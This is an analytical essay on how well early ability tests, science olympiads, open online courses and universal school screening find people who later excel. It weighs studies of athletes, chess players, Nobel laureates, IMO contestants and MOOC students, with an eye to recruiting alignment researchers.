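Chess gives a similar result. The review followed 77 players who had been in the world top ten for their age before 14, and traced back 26 who were in the adult top ten between 2015 and 2024. Again, nearly 90% were different people. The comparisons outside sport and chess are harder to interpret. One compares top school-leavers in Britain with graduates of its elite universities, which measures where people studied rather than how well they did there. In another, the top 1% in ability at 12 and the top 5% of earners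 in their thirties are 99% different people. Because the groups differ in size, they would be 80% different even if every gifted child became a top earner, and just over 99% different if ability and earnings were unrelated. Childhood ability does seem to be a weak predictor of who will be among the highest earners, but salary is a poor measure of scientific achievement.

### How a strong predictor can produce a small overlap

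Güllich and colleagues also report that, in seven samples with 1.8 million athletes, the odds of reaching a senior international championship were 49 times as high for junior internationals as for everybody else. This figure and their headline figure are both correct, though they seem to contradict each other. The table shows how they can both be true for 100,000 young athletes, using round numbers close to those in the review.

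| | Later a senior international | Never a senior international | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior international | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |
| Not a junior international | 440 | 98,560 | 99,000 |
| Total | 620 | 99,380 | 100,000 |

A junior international has an 18% chance of reaching the senior level, while anyone else has a chance of less than half a percent. But there are 99 times as many others, so they produce 440 senior internationals, compared with 180 from the junior internationals. Altogether, 1,440 people compete at junior or senior international level, and 180 of them (12.5%) compete at both.

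If early and adult performance both followed a bell curve, a correlation of about 0.7 would produce these numbers. No hiring method comes close to that on average. A reader who hears only that the two groups are "90% different" will therefore badly underrate early performance as a predictor.

Whether to select early also depends on the selector's goal. Someone with 1,000 places who wants as many future internationals as possible should give them to the junior internationals. Someone who wants to train most future internationals can't do it by early selection, because 71% of them are outside that group. Güllich and colleagues conclude that top early performance "is not a sensible selection criterion" and recommend looking for children who are above average but not at the top. Their overlap figures don't support this. Even if all 440 late developers came from the 9,000 athletes ranked just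 below the top 1,000, only about 5% of those athletes would succeed, against 18% of the top group. The case for choosing them has to rest on the separate evidence that the greatest adults started more slowly.

### Did the very best start more slowly?

Güllich and colleagues find that the best adult performers progressed more slowly when young than those just below them. Senior world-class athletes took up their main sport and reached their first championships later than national-class athletes. Players in the adult chess top three peaked 48 rating points above those ranked fourth to tenth, but at 14 they had been 62 points behind. (A player with a 62-point lead can expect to win about 59% of the points in a match.) The chess comparison involves only 24 players, all of whom at 14 would have easily beaten an ordinary player of that age.

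For science, the evidence comes from adulthood rather than childhood. One dataset compares the citations of 330 Nobel laureates in physics and chemistry with those of 1,595 nominees who didn't win. The laureates ranked lower at the start of the data, 28 years before the award or nomination, but both groups were already publishing by then. Another dataset compares 45 German laureates with 307 winners of Germany's highest national science award, and finds that the laureates were less likely to have held a student scholarship and took longer to become professors. These findings are compatible with SMPY, because someone can be in the top 1% at 13, publish steadily but without much notice at 30, and win a Nobel Prize at 60.

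Critics objected that the negative relation could come from studying only people who succeeded. The economics blog Marginal Revolution, in *How to rise to the very top?* (2025), gave the example of short players in the NBA, the top American basketball league. They do well because a short man gets in only if he is exceptionally good at everything else, not because being short helps. The researcher Michel Nivard, quoted by the Danish blog Punditokraterne in *Selektions bias* (2025), argued that early and adult performance can be positively related among people in general but negatively related among the elite, purely as a "mechanical consequence of selection". *Studying the Best Can Mislead*, a preprint, reports simulations and data from chess and athletics in which selection alone weakened or reversed the effects of early predictors. The result depended heavily on who stayed in the sample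 and how narrowly the researchers defined the elite.

Güllich and colleagues partly anticipated this. They argue that range restriction might hide a positive relation but couldn't turn it negative. They are right if early performance and the other causes of success follow bell curves, because selecting people by adult performance alone then weakens the relation but leaves it positive. But two common complications can reverse it. First, the other causes of success, including luck, may be heavy-tailed. The very best adults will then mostly owe their position to an extreme amount of something other than early ability, and their childhood results will look more ordinary than those of the people just below them. Second, the comparison group may favour fast starters. If national awards or Nobel nominations reward early prominence, slow starters who never quite reached the top will be missing from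 the comparison.

Nobody has shown how much of the reversal these complications explain, and some of it may be real. Still, a selector can't treat a slow start as a good sign, because hardly any of the people who start slowly become world-class.

### Early and late specialisation

The review also claims that future world-class performers spread their effort more widely when young. World-class athletes practised an average of two other sports over nine years of childhood and adolescence, and practised their main sport less than national-class athletes did. Successful juniors, by contrast, started early and concentrated on one sport.

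A group of 510 Nobel laureates in science had a greater number of serious pursuits outside it, such as music, crafts or another profession, than 2,900 members of leading scientific academies who never won the prize. German laureates had also worked in more disciplines than winners of Germany's national award. Pooling these comparisons gives a difference in breadth of 0.58 standard deviations, which would put the typical laureate ahead of about 72% of the comparison group. Among 20,040 scientists with long careers, a run of unusually influential papers tended to follow several years of work on varied topics. Among 911 operas by 59 famous composers, works tended to be more successful when the composer had experience in many genres, and less successful when the composer had long practice in the same genre as the opera.

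Güllich and colleagues offer three explanations. People who try several fields are more likely to find one that suits them, varied learning may make them better learners, and they are less likely to burn out or get stuck in something they no longer enjoy. The first explanation seems the most plausible for science, because a 13-year-old has met only a few of the subjects she might work on. But the comparisons are again between extremely successful people and slightly less successful ones, so the critics' objection applies here too. Biographers also write about the hobbies of Nobel laureates in more detail than those of other academy members, which may exaggerate the difference. Ability may also explain part of it, since people who find science easy have more time for other interests.

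This breadth is also compatible with a lot of specialised work, since many of the world-class adults had practised their own discipline intensively when young and were ahead of most people their age. The evidence is a reason for a programme not to require teenagers to drop everything else, or to mark down applicants who spent two years on another subject, but it is too weak to justify preferring generalists.

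### Choosing at 13, 18 and 25

A hard reasoning test at age 13 can identify a group in which perhaps one in three will earn a doctorate and one in four will publish something. That is accurate enough to justify small offers, such as a book, a summer course or an introduction to a research problem, but not to justify reserving scarce places for the children who pass, since about five in six future doctorates would go to people outside the group. The children also enter very different careers. One of the Duke group became a professional poker player, and another argued more than ten cases before the US Supreme Court. If a field that needs a few thousand people recruited this way, it would spend most of its effort on future doctors, lawyers and executives, and would wait at least ten years for the rest.

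The SAT can distinguish between very able children at 13, but not at 18. Lubinski and Benbow point out that nearly all of these children would by then score close to the maximum, so a university that relies on the test can't tell the top 1 in 200 from the top 1 in 10,000. A selector needs harder problems, such as those of the science olympiads, or examples of work the applicant chose to do. Interests are also easier to observe at this age. An 18-year-old who has started reading research papers has shown a kind of motivation that aptitude tests don't measure.

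The best evidence for waiting until 25 comes from the graduate students SMPY tracked. *Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades* (Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues, 2006) compared 586 of them with 380 people who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 before age 13. *Composing Meaningful Lives* (Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues, 2023) followed up with 525 of the students and 334 of the early high scorers at age 50, and found that the two groups had about equal creative achievements and professional standing. Ordinary doctoral admissions at strong departments had therefore picked people who did as well as the top scorers on a test at 12. Admissions had also picked people who had already chosen science, which a test at 12 can't do.

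Waiting until graduate school to select people misses those who were gifted as children but whose schools offered no advanced mathematics, or who took well-paid jobs at 21. The Nobel citation data also suggest that ranking researchers early in their careers would place some of the eventual best below others who achieve less. A programme that admits people at 25 misses fewer people in both groups if it accepts applicants from other fields and lets those it rejected reapply at 30.

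## How many leading scientists do olympiads find, and how many do they miss?

Many gifted students score close to the maximum on the SAT at 18, but very few can solve every problem in a science olympiad, an international contest for school pupils. The organisers also publish every contestant's results, going back decades, so economists have been able to look up what became of those who did well.

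### From an open contest to a team of six

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) began in 1959. Contests in physics, chemistry, informatics (mostly programming) and biology followed between 1967 and 1990. *Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2024) describes how countries choose their teams. In the United States, the first round is free to enter. The top few percent take a harder exam, the best 500 go on to the USA Mathematical Olympiad, and further tests and training camps reduce them to a team of six. Brazil's contest for public schools has a much wider base, with about 18 million entrants, some 90% of the school-age population. In other countries and subjects, sometimes only a small group of enthusiasts takes part.

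IMO contestants must be under 20 and not yet at university. They get nine hours over two days to solve six problems worth seven points each. About half win a medal, and about one in twelve wins gold.

An olympiad is therefore an open funnel in its early rounds and an extremely selective screen in its final ones, with the costly training reserved for people who have already passed several rounds. But a country of any size may send only six people, so the seventh-best pupil in a strong country stays at home even if she would have beaten most of the contestants.

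### Scores and later research

In *Invisible Geniuses* (2020), Agarwal and Gaule followed all 4,710 people who competed at the IMO between 1981 and 2000. They checked an online genealogy of mathematicians to see who had earned a doctorate, and counted each person's mathematics publications and citations up to 2015. About 22% had a doctorate in mathematics, and about 1% had been invited speakers at the International Congress of Mathematicians.

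Higher scorers did better on every measure. Among contestants from the same country, each extra point was associated with a one-percentage-point higher chance of earning a mathematics doctorate, 2.6% more publications and 4.3% more citations. A contestant who scored 30 was about 20 percentage points more likely to earn the doctorate than one from the same country who scored 10, and could expect more than twice as many citations. Points on the two hardest problems predicted these outcomes more strongly than points on the other four, which fits the argument that easy tests hide differences among very able people.

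These figures imply a correlation of a little under 0.3 between score and earning a mathematics doctorate, which is about how well an ability test predicts job performance in ordinary hiring. But these contestants had already passed several rounds of national selection, which narrows the range of ability among them. The correlation could be considerably higher among all pupils who enter the national contests.

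Agarwal and Gaule also found that IMO gold medalists with doctorates were 50 times as likely to win a Fields Medal as people with doctorates from the ten leading mathematics departments. The ratio rests on very few people, since the sample of contestants includes at most about ten Fields medalists. It also slightly overstates how well the olympiad identifies leading mathematicians, because Fields medalists must be under 40, which favours people who start fast.

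### Does the medal itself help?

A medal might bring confidence, a scholarship or a place at a better university, in which case olympiads would partly create the success they seem to predict. Agarwal and Gaule tested this by comparing contestants who scored just above and just below a medal cutoff. In 2000, for example, a contestant with 30 points won gold and one with 29 won silver. If the medal itself matters, contestants just above the cutoff should have noticeably better careers than those just below it.

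There was no detectable jump in outcomes at the medal cutoffs. With the cutoffs for all three medals pooled, a better medal raised the chance of a mathematics doctorate by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, give or take about five points, when the average was 28%. The estimated increase in publications was 1%, give or take 14%. A large average benefit is therefore unlikely, though a small one is possible. For gold medals alone, the margin of error is about 30 percentage points, which is too wide to tell whether gold helps a career more than silver does.

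The comparison also doesn't measure the benefits of training for the olympiad or reaching the team, since everybody in it had done both. Researchers could test for these benefits by comparing the last people to make each national team with the first people left out. A 2019 study of Brazil's contest, which Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang cite, suggests that recognition at a lower level has some effect. Pupils who won an honourable mention became more confident, and so did their schoolmates.

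### Equal scores, unequal careers

Contestants from poor countries went on to do much less mathematics than contestants from rich countries with the same score. Those from low-income countries produced about 29% fewer publications and received about 43% fewer citations. Agarwal and Gaule report these gaps as 34% and 56%, but their figures are differences in logarithms, which exaggerate large gaps when read as percentages. Low-income contestants were also 15 percentage points less likely to earn a mathematics doctorate, compared with a rate of 26% among those from high-income countries.

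Contestants from low-income countries scored about three points higher on average than those from high-income countries, so the gap can't be explained by a weaker group owing more of its high scores to luck. They may have trained harder, so that a given score reflects less ability, although Agarwal and Gaule think training facilities are probably better in rich countries. Some may have entered mainly to get into a good university and had no wish to become mathematicians. Otherwise the likely causes are weaker universities at home and a greater need to earn money early.

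The missing mathematicians didn't turn up in other university departments, and there is no clear sign of them in industry. An earlier draft, *Talent matters* (Agarwal and Gaulé, 2018), found that the gap had narrowed over time, but not among the highest scorers. Agarwal and Gaulé estimate that closing the gap for all low- and middle-income countries would raise contestants' total publications by about 10% and their citations by about 17%. These gains are modest because most of the loss happens before anybody reaches the IMO. High-income countries have about 15% of the world's population but produced 64% of the gold medalists, about ten times as many per head as everywhere else. As of 2020, Ethiopia, Sudan and the Democratic Republic of Congo had never sent anyone.

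National results can change, which suggests that they depend on more than the supply of gifted children. *From Medals to Momentum* (Lee, 2025) found that 40% of the countries that started in the bottom third of the IMO rankings, including Tunisia and the Philippines, had risen to the middle third. In the countries that improved, later contestants were more likely to study abroad and to attend a top-100 university.

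Some funders now try to keep medalists in science. The trading firm XTX Markets (2026) is paying for 50 more scholars a year in a Global Talent Fund programme, and says that about one in four recent IMO gold medalists worldwide has applied to or joined the programme. Agarwal and Gaule are both affiliated with the fund, so they have an interest in showing that medals predict success, but their data come largely from public records that others can check.

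### Prizewinners among medalists, and medalists among prizewinners

The Fields Medal rewards only mathematicians, so Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang (2025) looked at prizes across the sciences in a revised version of *Finding Young Einsteins*. They report that olympiad medalists win 10% of the world's most prestigious science prizes. Medalists are 20 times as likely to win one as graduates of top universities, and three in 100 IMO gold medalists win one.

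The 2024 draft gave lower figures, perhaps because it counted a longer list of about 125 awards, but it breaks the results down by subject. It matched 37,244 olympiad participants with the winners of 2,124 prizes awarded since 2010. Participants had won 107 of the prizes, or 5%. One in 56 IMO gold medalists had won a prize, compared with one in 862 former undergraduates of Caltech, the most successful university, and about one in 4,000 former undergraduates across ten leading universities.

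The table shows how many times more likely each kind of medalist was to win a prize than the average graduate of those ten universities.

| Olympiad | Gold | Silver | Bronze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 70 | 24 | 9 |
| Informatics | 17 | 4 | 6 |
| Physics | no clear difference | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| Chemistry | no clear difference | no clear difference | no clear difference |
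| Biology | no clear difference | no clear difference | no clear difference |

An IMO gold medal has very high precision for so rare an outcome. Only three in 100 gold medalists win a prize on the list, but that is about 60 times the rate among MIT graduates in the 2025 version. Recall is low, since even on the more favourable count, 90% of the prizes went to people without an olympiad medal. As with junior athletes, the list of gold medalists is an excellent place to find a few dozen likely winners, but it misses most of them.

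The comparison with universities is somewhat unfair to them. It includes their students in every subject, even those like history, whose students were very unlikely to win a science prize. It also includes people who started university as late as 2009, while the olympiad figures stop with the contestants of 2003, who have had longer to win prizes. The list of prizes also favours mathematicians. The draft's percentages imply that about 600 of the 2,124 prizes were for mathematics, far more than its share of the world's scientists. Olympiad participants won about 13% of the mathematics prizes but only about 2% of the others. An IMO medal is therefore mainly a good predictor of success in mathematics.

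### Why chemistry and biology medals predict so little

Leaving science doesn't explain why chemistry medalists win so few prizes. Agarwal and colleagues traced the 100 best performers in each olympiad held in 2000 and found that 66% of those in chemistry had earned a doctorate, compared with 66% in physics, 65% in mathematics, 48% in biology and 46% in informatics. Yet chemistry contestants had won only one prize between them, and biology contestants none.

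These results are less damning than they look because the comparison group, graduates of Harvard, Caltech and similar universities, is itself highly selected. The sample is also small. The biology olympiad admits four pupils per country, about 70 countries take part even now, and 60% of contestants get a medal, so the contests from 1990 to 2003 can't have produced many more than 2,300 medals. At the universities' average rate, those medalists would have won less than one prize in total. The data show that a biology medal predicts prizes far less well than an IMO medal does, but it may still help predict them.

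Agarwal and colleagues consider several reasons for the difference. Success in a laboratory science may depend more on equipment, money and luck. They doubt this explanation because IMO contestants also win prizes outside mathematics, but the contestants had won only 11 of these, which is thin evidence. Mathematics problems may also test a more general kind of reasoning. Finally, the mathematics olympiad may choose from more people, since it is older and pupils need only pen and paper to prepare. All three explanations may be true, but recruiting more widely would address only the last.

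### How many do olympiads really miss?

Recall is low partly because many of the prizewinners whom olympiads seem to have missed never had a chance to enter one. A scientist who won a major prize in 2015 at the age of 60 was 17 in 1972, before the informatics and biology olympiads existed. The United States didn't enter the IMO until 1974, and China didn't until 1985. All the olympiads together had about 345 contestants in 1985, compared with 1,800 in 2022. Recall should therefore rise as later generations reach the age at which scientists win prizes.

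Fields medalists give some idea of how high recall could rise, because they are young enough to have grown up with a large IMO. Former IMO medalists won 12 of the 22 Fields Medals awarded between 1994 and 2014, according to Agarwal and Gaulé. *Former IMO Contestants Among the 2026 Fields Medalists* (International Mathematical Olympiad, 2026) reports that two of that year's four winners were former contestants. Recall of about half is high for a contest that admits a few hundred teenagers a year. It is probably close to the most that any olympiad can achieve, since mathematics is the subject best suited to olympiads and the age limit excludes mathematicians who peak late.

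The other half were absent for various reasons. Some people dislike competing, some lose out to six better-prepared compatriots, and some live where nobody runs a contest. Preparation also takes a lot of time, which a teenager might prefer to spend on research or on several subjects.

Girls are the largest group that olympiads miss. Women made up 10% of IMO contestants in 2018. The European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad, to which each country sends four girls, started in 2012 to increase their number. *Career Paths of European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad (EGMO) Medalists* (2026) matched each medalist with male IMO contestants and compared what they did next. The women were less likely to study mathematics at university, complete a doctorate or publish, though perhaps slightly more likely to attend one of the world's top ten universities.

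These differences stopped being statistically significant when the comparison included only EGMO medalists who had also competed at the IMO. Part of the original gap may come from comparing girls who had not made a mixed national team with boys who had. But the smaller sample also makes any real difference harder to detect, and the earliest EGMO medalists are only in their early thirties. The study can't yet show whether a separate contest finds future mathematicians who would otherwise be lost. To test that, researchers would need to compare EGMO medalists with equally able girls who had no such contest to enter.

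### Where medalists work

Most medalists don't become mathematicians. Agarwal and Gaule searched online for the medalists in their sample and found 24% working as academic mathematicians, 13% in other academic fields and 18% in industry. They found no profile for most of the rest. The former contestants interviewed for UNSW's *What are the educational and career experiences of former Australian Olympians* (2022) included a medical doctor and people in technology and finance.

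Results from national contests are similar. In *Hard Problems*, Lyu (2025) traced 172 people who had won awards in the USA Mathematical Olympiad and found that about half had doctorates in mathematics or related fields. Gold medalists were more likely to stay in academia than those with honourable mentions. Lyu also studied the Putnam competition for university students. Of the 73 people who had ever finished in the top five, 45% later won an American government research grant, compared with 15% of the 494 who had only received an honourable mention. Lyu nevertheless reports no significant pattern among Putnam winners, which is hard to reconcile with a gap that large between groups of this size. The results are preliminary, but a contest at 20 may well identify future researchers better than one at 17, because the contestants have had time to find out whether they like the subject.

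*IMO/IOI奖牌得主18000人追踪* (听雨, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site QbitAI, summarises the best available figures for AI companies. They come from the investor Deedy Das's count of about 18,000 medalists in mathematics, informatics and physics. Das traced about half of them. Of those who had finished university, 36% worked in academia, 22% in software and technology and 12% in finance. OpenAI employed 38 of them, Anthropic 15 and the trading firm Jane Street 47.

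The two AI companies together therefore employed about 0.6% of the medalists Das could find. That share includes employees in every job, so the share in alignment research must be smaller unless many medalists do it elsewhere. The tracing is also biased, because successful people are easier to find online and Das says he had trouble with Chinese names, although China has been the most successful country at the IMO. The same article describes a smaller count that avoids the bias toward successful people by starting from complete team lists. A user of the Chinese forum Zhihu looked up all 43 members of China's IMO teams from 2006 to 2016 and found that 39 had gone on to a doctorate. Seven later worked for quantitative trading funds and five for technology companies.

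Medalists are nevertheless prominent in AI. Three members of OpenAI's founding team, Greg Brockman, Wojciech Zaremba and John Schulman, took part in olympiads. We can't estimate a medalist's chance of founding an AI company from such examples, because nobody lists the thousands of medalists who didn't. The examples also leave out people whom the olympiads turned away. According to the QbitAI article, Anthropic co-founder Dario Amodei reached the American physics training squad but not the team.

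### Is alignment research more like mathematics or laboratory science?

Alignment research has something in common with both. As in mathematics, a beginner can contribute early, and some theoretical work consists of definitions and proofs. But most projects are experiments on language models, and researchers need computing time, engineering skill and usually a mentor or team to run them. Most of the results are harder to check than a proof. Researchers also have to decide which questions are worth asking, while an olympiad contestant gets six questions that are known to have answers.

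Informatics is probably the closest comparison to alignment research, since so much of the daily work is programming. Informatics medals predict prizes better than medals in physics, chemistry or biology, but much less well than mathematics medals. A sensible selector would treat an olympiad medal as good evidence of technical ability and weak evidence of research judgement, and would never count the lack of one against a candidate, because many able people had no contest to enter.

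The value of olympiad skill may also be changing. All these career records come from people who trained when only humans could solve such problems. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reported that models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal level at the IMO in July 2025. If researchers can hand well-defined problems to a machine, choosing the problems and interpreting the answers become a larger part of their job, and olympiads don't test either. A medal may still indicate persistence and quick learning, which would remain useful.

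Recruiting medalists takes little effort, because their names are public and the five contests produce only about 1,000 a year. An alignment programme could offer each of them a reading list and a conversation with a researcher. If 2% eventually entered the field, it would gain 20 people a year. That would be well worth a few hundred hours of conversation, but a field that already employs a few thousand people would still have to find most of its new researchers elsewhere.

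## Do open courses and universal testing find people whom selective routes miss?

An olympiad can find only pupils who live where one is held. From 2011, several American universities put whole courses online, with computer-marked exercises and exams, and let anyone enrol for free. These are called massive open online courses, or MOOCs. A university that sets the same exam for 100,000 people is also running a large talent search, even if it doesn't intend to.

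### Who finishes an open course

Most people who sign up for a MOOC don't finish it, though the completion rate depends on who is counted. *The MOOC Pivot* (Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente, 2019) analysed every open course that Harvard and MIT had run on edX up to May 2018, a total of 261 courses and 12.67 million registrations. The table shows the last year of that data, from June 2017 to May 2018.

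| Who is counted | Number | Finished | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who registered | at least 1,717,000 | 30,650 | under 2% |
| Those who opened the course | 980,589 | 30,650 | 3.1% |
| Those who said they intended to finish | 42,005 | 6,478 | 15.4% |
| Those who paid for the certificate track | 46,326 | 21,321 | 46.0% |

The first row adds up the registrations by country, which are slightly incomplete. The third row looks like the fairest measure, but it covers only people who answered a survey at the start. It leaves out nearly four-fifths of the people who finished, presumably because most of them skipped the survey. Even among those who paid, more than half didn't finish. Over the five years for which Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente give these figures, completion fell from 5.0% to 3.1% among people who opened a course and hardly changed among those who paid.

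Completion rates are higher in other collections. *Massive Open Online Course Completion Rates Revisited* (Jordan, 2015) gathered published figures for 129 courses on many platforms and found that the median completion rate was 12.6% of everyone enrolled, with a range from 0.7% to 52.1%. *Initial Trends in Enrolment and Completion of Massive Open Online Courses* (Jordan, 2014) had put the average at 6.5%. Part of the rise is probably due to the many four-week courses from a single platform in the later collection, since shorter courses have higher completion rates. Organisers may also be quicker to publish good figures than bad ones.

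Most people who drop out of open courses do so at the beginning. About half of those who enrol never turn up, and the numbers level out after the second week. Isaac Chuang of MIT and Andrew Ho of Harvard studied 290 of the two universities' courses. According to MIT News's summary, 7,900 people opened some of the material in a typical course, 1,500 looked at half of it or more, and 500 earned a certificate. So about 6% of those who opened any material earned a certificate, compared with about a third of those who looked at half or more.

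### Completion and talent

A course's completion rate is a poor measure of how well it finds talent. Suppose that 10,000 people open a course, 20 of them would make strong researchers, and 300 finish. If 12 of the 20 finish, the completion rate is 3% and the recall, the share of strong candidates who finish, is 60%. One finisher in 25 is strong, compared with one in 500 at the start, so the course has worked well as a screen. If only one of the 20 is among the 300 finishers, the completion rate is still 3%, but the course has worked badly.

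People who drop out cost the organisers very little, because one more person can watch a recorded lecture at almost no expense. Many were never candidates for recruitment. The median age in Chuang and Ho's courses was 29, and 32% of survey respondents were or had been teachers, some of whom had presumably come to see how someone else taught the subject. Leaving in the second week can also be a sensible decision for someone who has found that the subject doesn't suit them.

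A low completion rate matters if able people leave for reasons that have nothing to do with ability, such as a job, a slow connection or having nobody to ask. To find out whether they do, a course could give everyone a short, hard test on the first day and check whether high scorers finish more often than the rest. This would measure what share of its able students the course keeps, but not whether it found anyone new, because a high scorer may already be on the way to a research career. To learn that, the organisers would have to follow their best students for several years and compare them with similar people who never took the course. If they invited everyone above some mark to an interview or a summer school, they could compare people just above the mark with people just below it.

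Without such an invitation, most people who take an open course don't return. Of the about 1.1 million people who took their first Harvard or MIT open course in 2015–16, only 12% took another the year after.

### Discoveries through open courses

The best-known discovery is Battushig Myanganbayar, a schoolboy from the Mongolian capital. In 2012, at 15, he got a perfect score in Circuits and Electronics, MIT's first MOOC, which was a version of a course for its second-year students. *The Boy Genius of Ulan Bator* (Pappano, 2013) reports that about 150,000 people took the course and 340 got a perfect score. MIT admitted him the next year, and its dean of admissions said the score proved that he could handle the work.

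The course didn't find Battushig by itself, though. His headmaster, Enkhmunkh Zurgaanjin, was the first Mongolian to graduate from MIT, and he had his pupils watch the free MIT lectures at home. He also persuaded a college friend, Tony Kim, who was working on a doctorate at Stanford, to come for ten weeks and run laboratory sessions. Kim brought three suitcases of electronics for them. Twenty pupils aged 13 to 17 enrolled, and about half dropped out. After the course, Kim and Zurgaanjin, who knew how to get Battushig into an American university, suggested that he apply to MIT.

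Battushig later drew a similar conclusion. In his third year at MIT, he was still a fan of MOOCs but questioned how much they help developing countries, because he thought knowledge was useless without opportunity (UBC, *This Mongolian teenager aced a MOOC*, 2016).

We would learn more from knowing who earned the other 339 perfect scores than from Battushig's case. If most of them were working engineers and students at good universities, the course had mainly tested people whom somebody had already selected. If a few dozen had no such history, the course was an excellent talent search that hardly anyone followed up. The exam also can't rank the 340 people who got full marks, just as the SAT can't separate the most able 18-year-olds. Nobody supervised the exam, so Battushig's perfect score was good evidence of his ability only because Kim had watched him work.

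According to an often-told story, none of the top scorers in Stanford's 2011 open course on artificial intelligence were Stanford students. That wouldn't prove that selective universities miss most of the talent, because there were so many online students that they would have filled most of the top places even if Stanford students were better on average. Suppose that 200 students take a course on campus and 20,000 finish it online, and that the campus students average a full standard deviation higher. About 27 of the 32 or so people who score at least three standard deviations above the online average will be online students, even though a campus student is 17 times as likely as an online student to score that high.

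MIT has since built an admissions route on online results. In a MicroMasters programme, anyone can take a series of graduate-level online courses and sit supervised exams. In subjects such as supply chain management, those who pass can apply to finish a master's degree on campus, and the online work counts towards it. This deals with several weaknesses of the Battushig case, because the exams are harder to cheat in, a series of courses gives more evidence than a single one, and there is a set route to admission. MIT can also compare these students' marks on campus with those of students it admitted in the usual way. Equal marks would be good evidence that online results can replace much of a normal application. But they would not show how the people who failed online would have done on campus, and a master's degree in supply chains involves much less original research than a fellowship.

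### Who enrols

*Democratizing education?* (Hansen and Reich, 2015) examined the home addresses of Americans who took any of 68 Harvard and MIT courses between 2012 and 2014. According to The Harvard Crimson (2015), the odds of taking part rose by 27% with each additional $20,000 in a neighbourhood's median income. The average participant lived in a neighbourhood with a median income $11,998 above the national figure. For those aged 13 to 17 the difference was $23,181, so the courses skewed most towards the well-off at the ages when they could most easily have changed someone's career. The Harvard Graduate School of Education reports that teenagers were also about 1.75 times as likely to finish if a parent had a bachelor's degree.

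An enrolment gap of 27% per $20,000 is fairly mild, though people often take these figures to mean that open courses failed to widen access. A neighbourhood that is $40,000 richer has about 1.6 times the odds of sending a participant, and in many selective settings the children of rich families outnumber those of poor families by far more than that. Hansen and Reich compared participants with the whole American population, but a comparison with the people selective routes admit would better show whether open courses find people whom those routes miss. Open courses could easily be the less skewed of the two. Hansen and Reich also point out, in an article about their study, that extraordinarily talented students from all backgrounds do succeed in these courses.

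Differences between countries are larger, but the most developed countries did not always do better. In Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente's figures for 2012–13, the first year, about 6.3% of registrations from the countries that the United Nations ranks lowest for human development ended in a certificate, compared with 5.2% from the most developed countries. The lowest-ranked countries accounted for 3.6% of registrations and 4.6% of certificates that year. By 2017–18, the rates had fallen to 0.5% and 1.5% respectively, and the lowest-ranked countries accounted for 3.2% of registrations and 1.4% of certificates, or 298 certificates in all.

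Certificates were free in the first year but cost money by 2017–18, which is probably the main reason for the reversal. The first participants from poor countries may also have been unusually determined. A small fee or a required payment card can exclude the people an open course is meant to find, and the organisers may then wrongly conclude that those people lack ability or persistence.

### Attempts to help people finish

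If able people leave because they are busy or disorganised, a simple reminder might keep them. Early results looked very promising. *Planning Prompts Increase and Forecast Course Completion in Massive Open Online Courses* (2017) reports a trial in which some students in three Harvard courses wrote down at the start how they planned to fit in the work. This raised completion by 29% and payment for certificates by 40%.

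The larger trials were disappointing. Kizilcec, Reich and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling up behavioral science interventions in online education*, tested this and several similar methods on about 250,000 students in 247 courses at Harvard, MIT and Stanford over two and a half years. They had expected medium to large effects, and Young (2020), in *Massive Study of Online Teaching Ends With Surprising — and ‘Deflating’ — Result*, writes that the team thought the methods were sure to succeed. Planning exercises made students more active in the first few weeks but did not raise the share who finished. The average benefit of such methods can shrink about tenfold when they are extended from a handful of courses to hundreds.

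In *Do Planning Prompts Increase Educational Success?*, Andor, Fels and colleagues also found no overall effect on completion in four large randomised trials. According to their entry in the AEA RCT Registry, the trials rule out an increase of more than 3%.

When students in developing countries wrote about how a course related to what they cared about, they were more likely to complete it, but only in courses where students from those countries had been finishing less often than others. Kizilcec and colleagues could hardly predict which courses those would be, even with machine learning, so the method is difficult to use. Still, writing a few sentences takes so little time that an organiser might ask everyone to do it.

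Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente argue that students benefit most from contact with advisers, tutors and fellow students, and that this contact costs about as much online as on campus. A course can therefore be open to everyone at almost no cost, or it can pay staff to support the people who enrol. BlueDot's courses, in which groups of about eight meet with a facilitator, are closer to the second kind, so MOOC completion rates are a poor guide to theirs.

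### Testing every child in a Florida district

Everyone in a MOOC has heard of it and decided to enrol. Universal screening requires neither, and the best study of it comes from American primary schools. Card and Giuliano's *Universal screening increases the representation of low-income and minority students* (2016) uses the records of a large school district in Florida. Dynarski identifies the district as Broward County in *Why Talented Black and Hispanic Students Can Go Undiscovered*.

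State law required an IQ of 130 to enter a gifted programme, or 116 for children who were learning English or whose families were poor enough to qualify for free or cheaper school meals. Until 2005, a child took the IQ test only if a parent or teacher asked for it. Parents who didn't want to wait could pay a private psychologist to do the test. In the two years before the change, 13 of the district's 140 larger primary schools had no gifted pupils in the third grade, when children are eight or nine. At the 13 schools with the fewest poor pupils, nearly 10% of third-graders were classed as gifted.

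In spring 2005 the district began giving every second-grader a test of reasoning with shapes, which needed no English. Teachers gave it in the classroom in less than an hour. Children who scored at least 130, or 115 if they were poor or learning English, could go on to the full IQ test. Parents and teachers could still refer children, and the IQ cutoffs stayed the same. The table shows what happened by the end of third grade. The last column adjusts for the trend already under way.

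| Pupils | Gifted, 2004–05 | Gifted, 2006–07 | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.3% | 5.5% | +45% |
| Neither poor nor learning English | 5.1% | 6.6% | +11% |
| Poor or learning English | 1.4% | 4.3% | +174% |
| White | 5.8% | 7.6% | +12% |
| Black | 1.1% | 2.7% | +74% |
| Hispanic | 2.1% | 5.7% | +118% |

The changes of 11% and 12% are small enough to be due to chance. For all pupils, the screening accounts for about 1.5 of the 2.2 percentage points. A comparison with similar schools elsewhere in Florida gives a similar estimate of 1.6 points.

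From these figures, we can estimate that referrals alone would have found about 73% of the gifted children whom the district identified in 2006–07, but only about 42% of those who were poor or learning English. Both percentages are upper limits on the share of gifted children whom referrals would find, because the new system surely missed some too.

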